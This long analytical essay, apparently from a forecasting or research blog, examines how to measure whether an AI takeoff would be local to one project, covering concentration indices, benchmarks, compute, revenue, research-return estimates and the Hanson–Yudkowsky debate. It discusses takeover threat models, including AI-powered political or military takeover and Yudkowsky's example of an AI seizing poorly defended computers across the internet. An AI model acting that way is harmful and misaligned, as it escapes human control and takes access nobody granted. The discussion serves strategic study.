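HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, one actor with everything scores 10,000, and a hundred equal actors score 100. The index is useful to a regulator who wants to know whether a few large firms could raise prices together. It is a bad measure of locality because it can give the same score to a world with one giant and a world with two.

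The index can give a lower score to a market whose leader is further ahead. Shares of 45, 45 and 10 score 2,025 + 2,025 + 100 = 4,150, though the two largest actors are level. One actor at 50 and ten at 5 score 2,500 + 250 = 2,750, though the leader is ten times the size of anyone else. The index can also move in the wrong direction. If the ten small actors merged, the leader would face an equal, but the score would rise from 2,750 to 5,000.

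The index is more informative near its maximum, because it is never more than a hundred times the largest percentage share. A score of 8,000 means that the largest share is at least 80%. But anyone who knows the shares well enough to calculate the index could look at the largest one directly.

### Capability and research

To calculate an actor's share of a quantity, an observer needs amounts that add up across actors and have a true zero. A ratio between two actors requires only the true zero. Lead time requires neither, because the observer only has to recognise when the runner-up reaches the level the leader has now.

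Most benchmarks can measure only lead time. MMLU, a multiple-choice test from 2020, is typical. GPT-2 scored 32.4% and GPT-3 scored 43.9%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, while random guessing gets 25%. GPT-3 did 1.4 times as well as GPT-2 by raw score, or 2.6 times as well counting only the points above chance, and neither ratio is more correct.

Benchmarks also saturate. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, but about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can get much above 93% without cheating. A leader that reaches this ceiling can keep improving without its score rising, so rivals that reach the same score a year later seem to have caught up, even if the real gap has grown.

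Combining many benchmarks helps with saturation, because harder tests can replace the ones that models have solved. The research organisation Epoch AI does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, the index uses item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. In the usual version, the chance of success depends on ability minus difficulty. Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty wouldn't change the predictions, so the zero is arbitrary, and a model that scores 150 isn't 25% more capable than one that scores 120.

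Pachocki wants developers to compare their progress by perplexity instead. Perplexity doesn't hit a ceiling when models solve a particular set of exam questions. Its main drawback, as Kaplan explained for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

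The omission is large enough to change who is ahead. In Kaplan's figures, as given in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than OpenAI's o3 (about 0.876 against 0.902), but o3 scores 149 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index and GPT-4.5 only 137. GPT-4o and o1, also from OpenAI, have about the same loss but are more than fifteen points apart on the index. If GPT-4.5 and o3 had come from rival companies, GPT-4.5's maker would have been ahead on loss and o3's maker ahead on the index.

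Companies also measure loss on their own data and in their own units. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves are comparable, not their heights. So an observer can see whether each company sped up, but not who is ahead, which is what matters for locality.

AI research output may be the best early sign of a local takeoff, because recursive self-improvement works through research. It is also the hardest measure for outsiders to observe. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report how much of their AI research AI performs, how well they oversee their AI agents and how they allocate compute. These numbers would be useful, but the share of research that AI performs doesn't measure how much research a lab produces. A lab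 where AI does 90% of the work could still discover less than a larger lab where AI does half.

### Compute and revenue

Compute avoids most of these problems. It has a true zero, it adds up across actors, and much of it sits in buildings that are hard to hide. But it ignores algorithms. A forum post, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, drew attention to Anthropic's statement that most of its frontier models had used no more than 10²⁶ operations, often considerably less, and read this as bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. (Someone replied that the statement covers most of the year's models, so the very strongest may have used more.)

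Davidson's *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* deals with this by using effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a company has 20% of the world's physical compute and its algorithms get four times as much out of each chip as everyone else's, it has half of the world's effective compute. But people outside a lab can't easily check how efficient its algorithms are, so effective compute is harder for them to measure than physical compute.

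Davidson also measures takeoff by the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, weighting the tasks by their economic value in 2022. Takeoff runs from 20% of tasks to 100%, and his best guess is that reaching 100% takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as reaching 20%. An observer could estimate the same share for each company's best model. The measure has a true zero, so one company's share can be expressed as a multiple of another's, but the shares can't be added together because two companies' models may be able to do the same tasks.

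Revenue is easy to find and add up, but it depends on prices. A company that supplies a hundred times as many AI services at a hundredth of the price earns the same revenue as before. Revenue also depends on competition. In one of Forethought's examples, American AI systems tell German workers how to build robots in existing German factories. A single AI company might charge enough to take most of the gains, but competition among several companies might leave most of them to the Germans. A company that keeps its best model for its own research, as in the UberTool plan, may earn nothing from it directly.

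Dividing a company's revenue by world GDP overstates its share of world output, because much of that revenue goes to suppliers.

### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, thinks economic output is the wrong thing to watch, although it is what most people have in mind when they ask whether someone could outgrow the world. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), he is mainly concerned with a "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Advances in AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but the two may require different capabilities and follow after different delays, so he sees no reason to expect them to arrive together.

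He suggests several ways the point of no return could come first. To transform the economy, AI probably has to be cheaper than the people whose jobs it does, but a system that costs a million dollars a day could still be worth running as the power behind a political faction. Designing, testing and mass-producing new robots may take a few years, while a political or military takeover might take less. Cortés, for example, conquered Mexico in two years. Superpowers in a cold war might also keep their best technology off the market. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* points out that regulation could have a similar effect. If governments keep AI out of fields such as housing and medicine, the world could have very strong AI tools without getting much richer.

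Two of Kokotajlo's longer scenarios show that world output can be a poor measure of locality. In one, many projects share the progress, but their new products take years to reach the world. When they do, growth goes from 3% a year to 300% without stopping in between, which is a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition. In the other, a government and a leading tech company take over all the country's major computing centres and build a human-level AI. The AI costs $10,000 per hour of thought, which is too much to change the economy quickly, so world output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. This is a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, even though a single giant project built the AI.

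Kokotajlo would rather call a takeoff slow if, before the point of no return, there are warning shots, the AI systems are diverse, people are alarmed, progress is spread over many projects and the world is already changing in strange ways. This definition is closer to what he cares about, but it includes locality in the definition of speed. A slow takeoff is then partly global by definition, which makes it hard to ask whether a slow takeoff would also be a global one.

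He also offered a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, but world output didn't start growing much faster until around 1850. A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay replied that growth in the leading countries was already extraordinary by 1700, and put Britain's population growth at 0.14% a year. A population growing at that rate takes 500 years to double, which is still fast by earlier standards. If the world had kept it up from 5000 BC to AD 1000, its population would have grown 4,000-fold, while the usual rough estimates are closer to fifty-fold.

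Kokotajlo accepted that the Industrial Revolution supported his argument less than he had thought. He also accepted that output in the most advanced countries is a better metric than world output, because growth will presumably speed up there first. This matters for locality because world output combines the leader's output with everyone else's, which can hide a local acceleration until it is large.

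In a later review of the essay, Kokotajlo reported that Christiano had answered the point about delay by arguing that AI products have much shorter development cycles than earlier products. Companies could therefore deploy each generation and speed up the economy in the months or years before a much better one exists. Kokotajlo found this helpful but still expects the point of no return to come first. Neither had much evidence at the time about how quickly the economy would adopt very capable AI.

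Even if Kokotajlo is right, a very large share of world output is strong evidence of power, because an actor with more than half of it could probably dominate the rest of the world by brute force. But a small share is only weak evidence that an actor is harmless, because its capability may be years ahead of its sales.

### Concentration of development, services and control

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has proposed that people stop asking whether takeoff will be fast or slow and ask how concentrated it will be, on a spectrum from one organisation in one country to many organisations in many countries. Barnett (2024), in *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, agreed that this is important but thought the word "concentrated" was too vague. He split it into three dimensions:

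- **Development:** how far a few actors dominate the making of the most advanced models. An observer could measure this by shares of compute, revenue or research breakthroughs.
- **Service provision:** how few companies run the models and sell access to them. A handful of developers might license their models to thousands of hosts.
- **Control:** who decides what the AI systems do. This could be one government at one extreme and billions of separate users at the other.

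Locality mainly concerns development, because an actor can use its gains there to make further gains. Service provision also matters if the quantity being measured is revenue or output. Control has more to do with who ends up in charge, and it can become concentrated without any actor outgrowing the others. For example, a government could take command of every AI company in its territory in a day.

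Barnett's dimensions also describe a single moment, while locality is about growth. Three companies might do nearly all AI development throughout a takeoff without any of them gaining on the other two. Development would be very concentrated, but the takeoff would not be local to any of the three.

A commenter on Barnett's essay objected that the dimensions depend on one another, because whoever dominates development or hosting can cut everyone else off during a takeoff. On this view, users keep control only as long as the developer allows. Barnett compared AI to rented servers. Amazon could in principle seize the computers its customers use, but it depends on their money, and contracts and the law protect them. If it turned out that a company could easily seize control of all the AIs it hosts, he said, then people had been mistaken about how concentrated control was.

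This preserves the distinction but doesn't make it useful for forecasting. Amazon's restraint depends on its servers being worth more to its customers than to Amazon. During a local takeoff, a developer might begin to gain more from using its models for its own research than from renting them out, and its customers would then have much less control than it had seemed.

One could also compare AI systems as a group with people. A commenter on *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* thought that Hanson's main concern in 2008 was closest to "human-relative" speed, meaning how much faster AI's intelligence grows than humans' does. That relative speed depends largely on how much people can learn from AI systems and do their own work through them.

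### How large a share counts

Hanson's test for a local intelligence explosion is having more power than the rest of the world combined, which means a share of over 50%. Forethought's essay also uses that figure: a country with over 50% of world output might go on to outgrow everyone else. The essay leaves open whether copying by other countries would get in the way at over 90%. In its simplest model, the leader eventually ends up with over 99%.

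These thresholds are much further apart than they look. The table shows how many doublings an actor would have to gain on the rest of the world to reach each one, starting from either a quarter of world output (roughly the United States' share) or 0.1%.

| Threshold | Leader's output compared with everyone else's | Doublings to gain from 25% | Doublings to gain from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | equal | 1.6 | 10.0 |
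| 90% | 9 times | 4.8 | 13.1 |
| 99% | 99 times | 8.2 | 16.6 |

Measured in log-odds, a country that starts with a quarter of the world's output has gone only about a fifth of the way to 99% when it reaches 50%. A firm that starts at 0.1% has gone most of the way by then. The choice between a 50% and a 99% threshold therefore matters a great deal in an argument about the United States and much less in one about a company.

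Some people state the threshold as a head start instead. One commenter on Forethought's essay thought even a small nation could outgrow the world if it entered an intelligence explosion years, or perhaps only months, before anyone else, provided other countries didn't attack it or impose a very strong embargo. Whether months would be enough depends on the doubling time. If the rest of the world barely grows, a country with 1% of world output needs 6.6 doublings to reach 50%. That requires a head start of about seven months if its output doubles every month, or nearly seven years if it doubles every year.

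## What keeps gains inside one project

A head start matters little if rivals soon have whatever the leader discovers, or if the leader slows down as it gets further ahead. So a local takeoff needs something that keeps gains inside one project, and is more likely if each gain speeds up the next.

### When a lead widens by itself

Suppose a project's capability A grows at the rate

dA/dt = kA^(1+b)

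and no project learns anything from any other. Dividing by A gives the proportional growth rate, kA^b. If b is above 0, the more capable project grows faster in proportion, and its ratio to the runner-up widens. If b is 0, every project grows at the same rate k and the ratio holds. If b is below 0, the leader grows more slowly and the ratio narrows.

With b = 1, the solution is A(t) = A₀ / (1 − kA₀t), the same curve as in Forethought's model of two countries. In the table, the leader starts at 25 and the runner-up at 20, with k = 0.001 a year.

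| Year | Leader | Runner-up | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 20 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 50 | 33 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| 38 | 500 | 83 | 6 |

The leader's capability becomes infinite in year 40, when the runner-up has only reached 100, so this model too has to break down before then. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* reviews many growth equations of this kind, and any exponent above one produces such an infinity.

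With b = −1, both projects add the same amount each year. Once each has added 100, they are at 125 and 120, and the ratio between them has fallen to 1.04.

A lead widens by itself only if being ahead raises the growth rate, so a lot depends on the value of b for AI research.

### Trading what AIs have learned

The model also assumes that projects learn nothing from one another. In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky gave a technical reason to expect something close to that. He found almost no trade in "cognitive content" among AI projects at the time, meaning what a program has already learned rather than the raw data it learned from. A chess programmer could get a database of past games, but the new program had to redo the learning.

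He thought even two copies of one program would have trouble sharing what they learned. If both saw an apple for the first time and each formed its own concept of it, their later thoughts about apples would effectively be in different languages. Two AIs with different designs would find sharing harder still, and a code change that improved one would be of little use to the other.

Yudkowsky allowed for some exceptions. Designers could deliberately build a family of AIs that trade with one another, and a new general algorithm might be worth selling, though only a few algorithms had ever been widely used. Very advanced AIs might overcome the barrier altogether. But he argued that AIs able to understand and install each other's algorithms could already do AI theory, so the takeoff would have begun before they started trading.

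He said that anyone who expected this situation to change should make the case for it. The situation has since changed a great deal. The leading language models are nearly all variants of the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Labs have also published methods for balancing a model's size against its training data and for using reinforcement learning to train models to reason. A technique that works in one lab now has a good chance of working in another. Language models also share a language without anyone having designed one for them, because they all learned from human text, so one model can learn from explanations or worked examples written by a completely different model.

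A narrower version of the argument still holds, because engineers can't simply copy a skill from one model's weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) into a model with a different layout. Copies of the same model don't have this problem. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, suggest that copies could share their internal activations directly, while people have to use slow and imprecise language. They guess that better coordination might make learning three to ten times as efficient. A company could have that advantage among its own million copies and exchange only text with everyone else's AIs, though rivals could still learn a lot from text and code.

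### Architecture and content

One team can get ahead more easily the more an AI's ability depends on a few deep insights into how to build it, rather than on everything it then has to learn.

In December 2008, Hanson argued that knowledge is important, citing Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering facts by hand. Its founder, Douglas Lenat, had concluded that progress was limited by content and that the software around it played a supporting role. Hanson wrote that if people overrate architecture, a foom based on better architecture is less plausible.

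Yudkowsky replied that Cyc knew almost nothing. Replacing all its English labels with random strings would erase most of its apparent knowledge, he argued, whereas the chess computer Deep Blue would play exactly as before if its labels were replaced. Hanson pointed out that doing the same to every word a person spoke or heard would also ruin their ability to converse.

Yudkowsky then brought up chimpanzees, which share about 95% of human DNA and much of the brain's overall structure. A trainer can teach a chimpanzee to hold up signs for "Paris", "is capital of" and "France" in the right order, but nobody can explain to it that Paris is the capital of France. On this view, a modest difference in architecture determines whether content is useful at all. Hanson answered that computers already do many things that nobody can train a chimpanzee to do.

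In February 2010, before the Jane Street debate, Hanson compared minds to cities. The land around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002, about a quarter of the value of all land in developed countries on the figures he used, and nobody really understands why the city works so well. He imagined geniuses who discover a deep mathematical theory of cities, build a far better city, use the profits to find an even better theory, and eventually rule the world. Nobody worries about this, he wrote, because a good city mostly comes from "getting lots of details right". He thought minds were similar, with so many interdependent parts that gradual improvement works best.

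Language models partly support both views. They learned their knowledge rather than having people type it in as facts, and the learning method mattered much more than Lenat thought. But that method needed far more human writing than a small team could have produced, as well as an enormous amount of computing power.

The transformer is one of the field's best examples of an architectural insight. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found it brings large gains at high training compute but relatively small ones at low compute. If a small team with little compute had discovered it alone, they might not have noticed how good it was. A large company that made a similar discovery today could use it at full scale immediately, and might not publish it.

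### Secrecy and internal use

Secrecy can now keep some gains inside one project, as Yudkowsky expected incompatible designs to do. A company that keeps a training method secret has an advantage until rivals copy the method, learn it from former staff or discover it themselves.

A company can also keep its models to itself. Chan and colleagues write that when AI systems can automate research, companies use them internally first, so outsiders might not see how much research has become automated. If an unreleased model is better at AI research than anything on the market, the company will probably finish its next model sooner than its rivals finish theirs, and it can hold that one back too. But holding models back costs money. A chip that is running automated researchers, testing ideas or training a new model can't serve customers at the same time, and revenue from customers pays for more chips.

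How much the company gains depends on how far AI speeds up its research. Chan and colleagues, whose co-authors include OpenAI's Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, collected figures from the companies:

- **Anthropic:** AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.
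- **OpenAI:** Staff use AI assistance in practically all parts of the company, and agents that run code help to train, evaluate and secure future models.
- **Google:** Staff use AI in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas, to different degrees depending on the task.

These figures don't directly measure how much faster the work goes. If AI did 26% of the work without taking up any human time, and people did the other 74% exactly as before, the same staff would do about 1.35 times as much work. The speed-up could be smaller, because AI may get the easier tasks and people have to check its work. It could also be larger, because AI helps people with the work they still do. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

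A company that worked 1.35 times as fast as a rival would gain about four months on it each year, if progress were proportional to work done. But three competing companies report heavy use of AI in research. If they all speed up by a third, none of them gains on the others, though all three gain on companies without such AI. So for now, using AI in research probably widens the gap between a small group of leading companies and everyone else more than it widens any one company's lead over the rest of that group.

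Chan and colleagues think that productivity gains have not yet reached the level that would trigger an intelligence explosion, but that gains from newer systems are probably getting close.

### A software intelligence explosion

A software intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement through software alone. AI would do all AI research, and progress would accelerate without new chips. "Software" covers algorithms, data, fine-tuning and everything else that improves AI apart from extra compute.

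In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) expect an explosion driven by software alone to concentrate power in one company or country. They expect a "full-stack" explosion, which would also include improvements in designing and manufacturing chips, to involve many countries and industries. A company can run better software almost immediately on chips it already has, while new chips require suppliers and years of manufacturing and construction. In 2008, Hanson listed this kind of interdependence as one factor that limits how far one competitor pulls ahead, because part of the winner's gains goes to its suppliers.

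*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the world could make a century of technological progress in under ten years because AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive labour. This argument doesn't depend on who owns the AIs.

A single company could still have an enormous AI workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day (tokens are the pieces of text that models read and write). AI agents use about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher up to a day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while a frontier company currently employs thousands of people. The calculation assumes that expert-level AI researchers would cost no more to run than today's systems.

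Davidson and Houlden simulate the explosion itself. They start when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. The company's supply of compute stays fixed, and nobody pauses to understand the new systems or check that they are safe. Three numbers mostly determine the result:

- **The initial speed-up:** how much faster software progress becomes when AI takes over the research. Their median guess is 8 times, with a range from 2 to 32.
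- **The returns to research, r:** how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.
- **The distance to the limits of software:** between 6 and 16 years of progress at recent rates.

They find a roughly 60% chance that the company would make more than three years of AI progress in one year, and a 20% chance of more than ten. In recent years the effective compute behind AI has grown about tenfold a year, so three years of progress means a thousandfold increase. A rival that continued at the old pace would have grown only tenfold in that year, leaving it behind by a factor of 100.

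### Estimates of the returns to research

Davidson and Houlden count software as twice as good when it is as useful as having twice as many AI researchers. If r is above 1, doubling research effort therefore more than doubles the workforce, so the next doubling comes sooner and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows. An r above 1 corresponds to a b above 0 in the earlier model.

The main reason to doubt that r is above 1 is that ideas get harder to find. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first. Drug companies got more than forty approved drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, chip researchers had to increase their efforts eighteenfold to keep Moore's Law going. Thorstad argues that AI systems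 doing research would face the same problem, because ideas get harder to find no matter who is looking for them.

If so, a leader would run into the hard problems first, and its rivals would have some time to catch up. But the chip example is weaker evidence for a slowdown than it looks. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while effort grew eighteenfold, or about four doublings. That implies an r of about 5, though this overstates what extra labour alone could achieve, since the effort includes spending on equipment. If better chips had proportionally increased the number of chip researchers, the workforce would have grown much faster than the difficulty of the problems.

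For AI software, Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They start with computer vision, where training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. They raise this to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable models, and then to 4 to include improvements made after the main training. They cut it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have new scales of hardware to explore, and to 1.2 because returns probably get worse over time. The adjustments are rough guesses, and without the first, which doubles the figure, the result would be below 1.

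*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) also uses historical data. Chan and colleagues report that its central estimates for three areas of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% credible interval extends below 1 in two of them.

Even an r well above 1 doesn't guarantee that a leader will pull far ahead. The relationship is

b = p(1 − 1/r)

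where p is how many times the pace of progress doubles when the number of researchers working in parallel doubles. The table begins with a leader 1.25 times as good as the runner-up and shows the ratio once the runner-up has improved 100-fold, if nobody copies anybody and b stays constant.

| Estimate | r | p | b | Leader's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden, lowest r | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.45 | 1.03 |
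| Davidson and Houlden, median | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 1.3 |
| Davidson and Houlden, highest r | 3.6 | 0.3 | 0.22 | 1.9 |
| Chan and colleagues | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.39 | 6.0 |

Chan and colleagues get a far larger margin than the median case mostly because their p is 1.4, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. That seems high, since researchers working in parallel tend to duplicate each other's efforts, and many growth models assume that p is at most 1. If p were 1 and r stayed the same, the leader's ratio would be 2.4.

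The margin may not last, either. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls as software approaches its limits. With their median values, r reaches 1 after a sixth of the possible doublings. Soon after that, the leader would grow more slowly than the runner-up and the gap would start to close, though the leader might already have used its advantage by then.

The initial speed-up could matter more than r. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, so if progress became eight times as fast, software would double about every 11 days. A one-month lead would then mean a 6.3-fold advantage in software, compared with 1.26-fold at the old pace. So even if r is exactly 1, the first company to automate its research could open a large gap before the second does, and keep it as long as it stayed a month ahead.

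Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, questions whether one number can describe the returns. In most such models, enough first-year computer science students could outperform Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He thinks this is implausible, so he separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much research a chip produces on those tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

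Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and an explosion happens in 49% of his simulations. The efficiency figure could plausibly be from 0.45 to 2.52, and existing measurements of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. If efficiency returns are 1.07, the acceleration would be so slight that a lead would barely widen by itself. But if he is right about capability, a rival with a weaker model couldn't compensate just by running more copies.

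### Compute for experiments

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and a larger AI workforce doesn't provide more. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes and answers Epoch AI's objection that software progress might accelerate only until it runs out of compute for experiments. How soon that happens depends on how well research labour can substitute for compute. Epoch knew of no good estimate, but noted that inputs elsewhere in the economy often can't easily replace each other.

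Economists often describe this with the formula

R = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where R is the total research input, L is labour, C is compute, and both start at 1. When ρ is below 0, even infinite labour can only raise R to a fixed ceiling. At ρ = −1 the ceiling is 2, so an unlimited number of AI researchers would at most double the research input. At ρ = −0.2 the ceiling is 32. A bottleneck could therefore prevent an endless explosion and still allow a very large speed-up.

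The evidence on compute bottlenecks is divided. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) finds that labour and compute are strong substitutes in one model and strong complements in another. Chan and colleagues explain that an explosion looks impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms wouldn't help, because they would reduce the compute needed for both by the same factor. Ho and Whitfill find that allowing for compute bottlenecks cuts the returns about threefold, to below 1, which would shrink a leader's proportional lead.

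People who expect an explosion reply that AI systems doing research would use compute better than humans do. These systems could run smaller experiments, choose them more carefully and catch bugs before wasting a run. Labs already predict the behaviour of large models from much smaller ones. Davidson and Houlden also cite interviews in which human researchers thought that a tenfold cut in compute would slow their progress by only 40%, compared with about 90% if compute were the only constraint. But the researchers were giving opinions about a situation they haven't faced, and a tenfold cut is small compared with the 900-fold increase in labour that Davidson and Houlden simulate.

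If experiments turn out to be the bottleneck, a company with brilliant automated researchers but few chips would have trouble pulling away from a competitor with many chips. The takeoff could still be local, but the company with the most compute would be more likely to pull ahead.

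## What spreads gains across the economy

A company with secret methods and plenty of chips can still lose its lead if rivals learn what it knows, buy what it makes or share its suppliers. Hanson expects a global takeoff largely because he thinks these processes have become stronger over history, so that being first has brought less advantage each time.

### First movers in earlier transitions

Hanson's 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, estimates the doubling time of each growth mode. The number of hunters grew from about 10,000 to 4 million in two million years, doubling every quarter of a million years. Farming doubled every 900 years, about 250 times as fast, and industry doubles every 15 years, 60 times as fast as farming. Dividing 15 years by these speedups of 250 and 60 gives three weeks and three months, so his forecast of a week to a month for the next mode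 is faster than the past pattern it is based on.

These figures describe the growth of the whole world. Hanson gave no comparable figures for how much the first movers gained on everyone else, only a rough ranking. Earth's present form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other, while the first farmers and industrialists gained far less. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but gained little on the rest of Western Europe, though Western Europe gained more on outsiders.

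*Outside View of Singularity* offers three possible explanations for the decline. One is that a doubling now spans fewer generations. At 25 years to a generation, a doubling took about 10,000 generations among hunters, 36 among farmers and less than one in industry. If a group raised 1% more surviving children per generation than its neighbours, during a head start lasting a tenth of a doubling time, it would outgrow them about 20,000-fold among hunters but by less than 4% among farmers.

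Hanson warned that this explanation is sensitive to generation times, and AI might reverse it. If a company could copy a trained model in an hour, hundreds of generations could fit into each doubling even if the economy doubled every month, provided there were chips to run them on.

Hanson had more confidence in the other two explanations, which concern information and interdependence. A useful gene spreads only as its carriers displace everyone else, but neighbours can copy a plough, so ploughing can spread without the inventor's descendants taking over the valley. Groups that depend on one another also find it hard to displace each other, which Hanson thought was why Western Europe, and not Britain alone, was the winner in industry. He expected small groups to find it even harder to displace others as larger parts of the world come to depend on each other.

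Three transitions are weak evidence of a trend. Even if first movers' gains varied at random, they would fall in descending order one time in six. The first mover also changes from a species to a farming population to a country. If Western Europe is counted as the first mover in the last case, the Industrial Revolution looks quite local. So the history may show that winners have become larger groups, which is evidence against a small project outgrowing the world but much weaker evidence against a bloc of rich countries doing so.

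Yudkowsky objected to putting these events in one category. In his published debate with Hanson, he wrote that using one word for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI came close to assuming Hanson's conclusion. The only event he would compare with self-improving AI was the origin of life, where the first molecule that could copy itself had nothing outside itself to exchange improvements with. Hanson's explanation fits that case fairly well, because the winner took everything when nothing else could copy it. Hanson and Yudkowsky still needed to settle whether anyone could copy an AI project.

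In 2008, a reader replied to Hanson that AI code is easier to hide than a farm or factory, and thought that nobody could copy it. He added that a company could sell robots without giving away their software if it used tamper-proof hardware. This is a serious objection, since a visitor can see how a loom works but an AI company's customers see only what the model writes. However, software is easier to steal than a factory, because a thief who reaches the right server can take a perfect copy of the model. Rivals may not even need the code if they can work out the method from what the model does.

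### What makes competitors' success vary

Hanson's "Friendliness Factors" post lists fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead. The table groups them by topic and includes a judgement about today's AI industry.

| What the factors concern | Hanson's factors | Likely effect in AI today |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Unequal resources; past wins that help with the next; resources that are cheap to grab and defend | More local |
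| The contest | Number of competitors; effort before anyone compares results; dependence on a few crucial design choices | Mixed |
| Links between competitors | Supplying one another; information leaks; shared standards; legal barriers to sharing | More global |
| Limits on winning | Antitrust; owning shares in rivals or having the same values | Slightly more global |
| Customers | Separate niches; sensitivity to quality; preference for what others use | Mixed |

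Resources are the strongest reason to expect a local takeoff. Companies with successful models earn money to buy more chips, and their models help build the next ones. Yudkowsky described an extreme case in which an AI takes over poorly defended computers across the internet and then defends them against other AIs.

More competition makes it harder for the leader to leave the runner-up behind but easier to leave the typical company behind. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of three companies will on average be 0.85 standard deviations ahead of the second and also 0.85 above the average company. With ten companies, the best will be only 0.54 ahead of the second but 1.54 above the average. Someone who tracks only the second-placed lab will therefore miss the leader's wider lead over the typical company.

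Hanson also expected wider gaps between competitors' scores when they work longer before anyone compares their results. AI companies now release models at least every few months, which gives rivals frequent chances to see what works. If a company stopped releasing its best models, the time between these comparisons would grow.

Hanson used the board game *Imperial* to illustrate owning shares in rivals. Each player is a banker who lends to warring nations, and a player whose nation faces an attack can sometimes buy control of the attacker instead of fighting. Some AI companies have similar ties. Google, for example, owns part of Anthropic and competes with it. Hanson thought such deals would lead companies to share more information but also to mind less if somebody else won, so they could make a lopsided result either less likely or easier to accept.

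Hanson attributed the fall in first movers' gains mainly to information leaking more easily, helped by shared standards. A few weeks later, in "Shared AI Wins", he applied this to AI. New technologies tend to start in many forms and converge on one. Early cars ran on steam as well as petrol, and some cities sent mail through pneumatic tubes. Once a standard takes hold, competitors work on small variations and those who stick with odd designs fall behind. Hanson expected AI to follow this pattern, while Yudkowsky thought incompatible designs would keep improvements within the projects that made them. The near-universal use of transformers supports Hanson's view, though he had suggested that the shared content might come from Cyc's hand-entered facts or from brain emulations, and it came from the internet instead.

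### A few large steps or many small ones

Of the fifteen factors, Hanson has returned most often to what he calls lumpiness. Progress is lumpy if most of it comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones. A team that makes one large advance can get far ahead of the others, but no team is likely to make most of a thousand small ones.

He argues that complex things have many parts, so even a spectacular improvement to one part of a tractor, his example in the IEEE Spectrum article, improves the tractor only a little. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he pointed to the best locomotive available at each date since about 1800, and said the biggest jumps were a small part of the total improvement. He accepted that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was a jump, but thought it was no larger than others in seventy years of computing.

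Hanson's most specific evidence is about citations. If some fields had unusually lumpy progress, he would expect a few of their papers to get an unusually large share of the citations. Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008), in *Universality of citation distributions*, divided each paper's citations by its field's average and found that the distributions for the disciplines they studied then fell on the same curve. Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, checked this on a large scale and found that many fields have fairly similar curves but quite a few don't.

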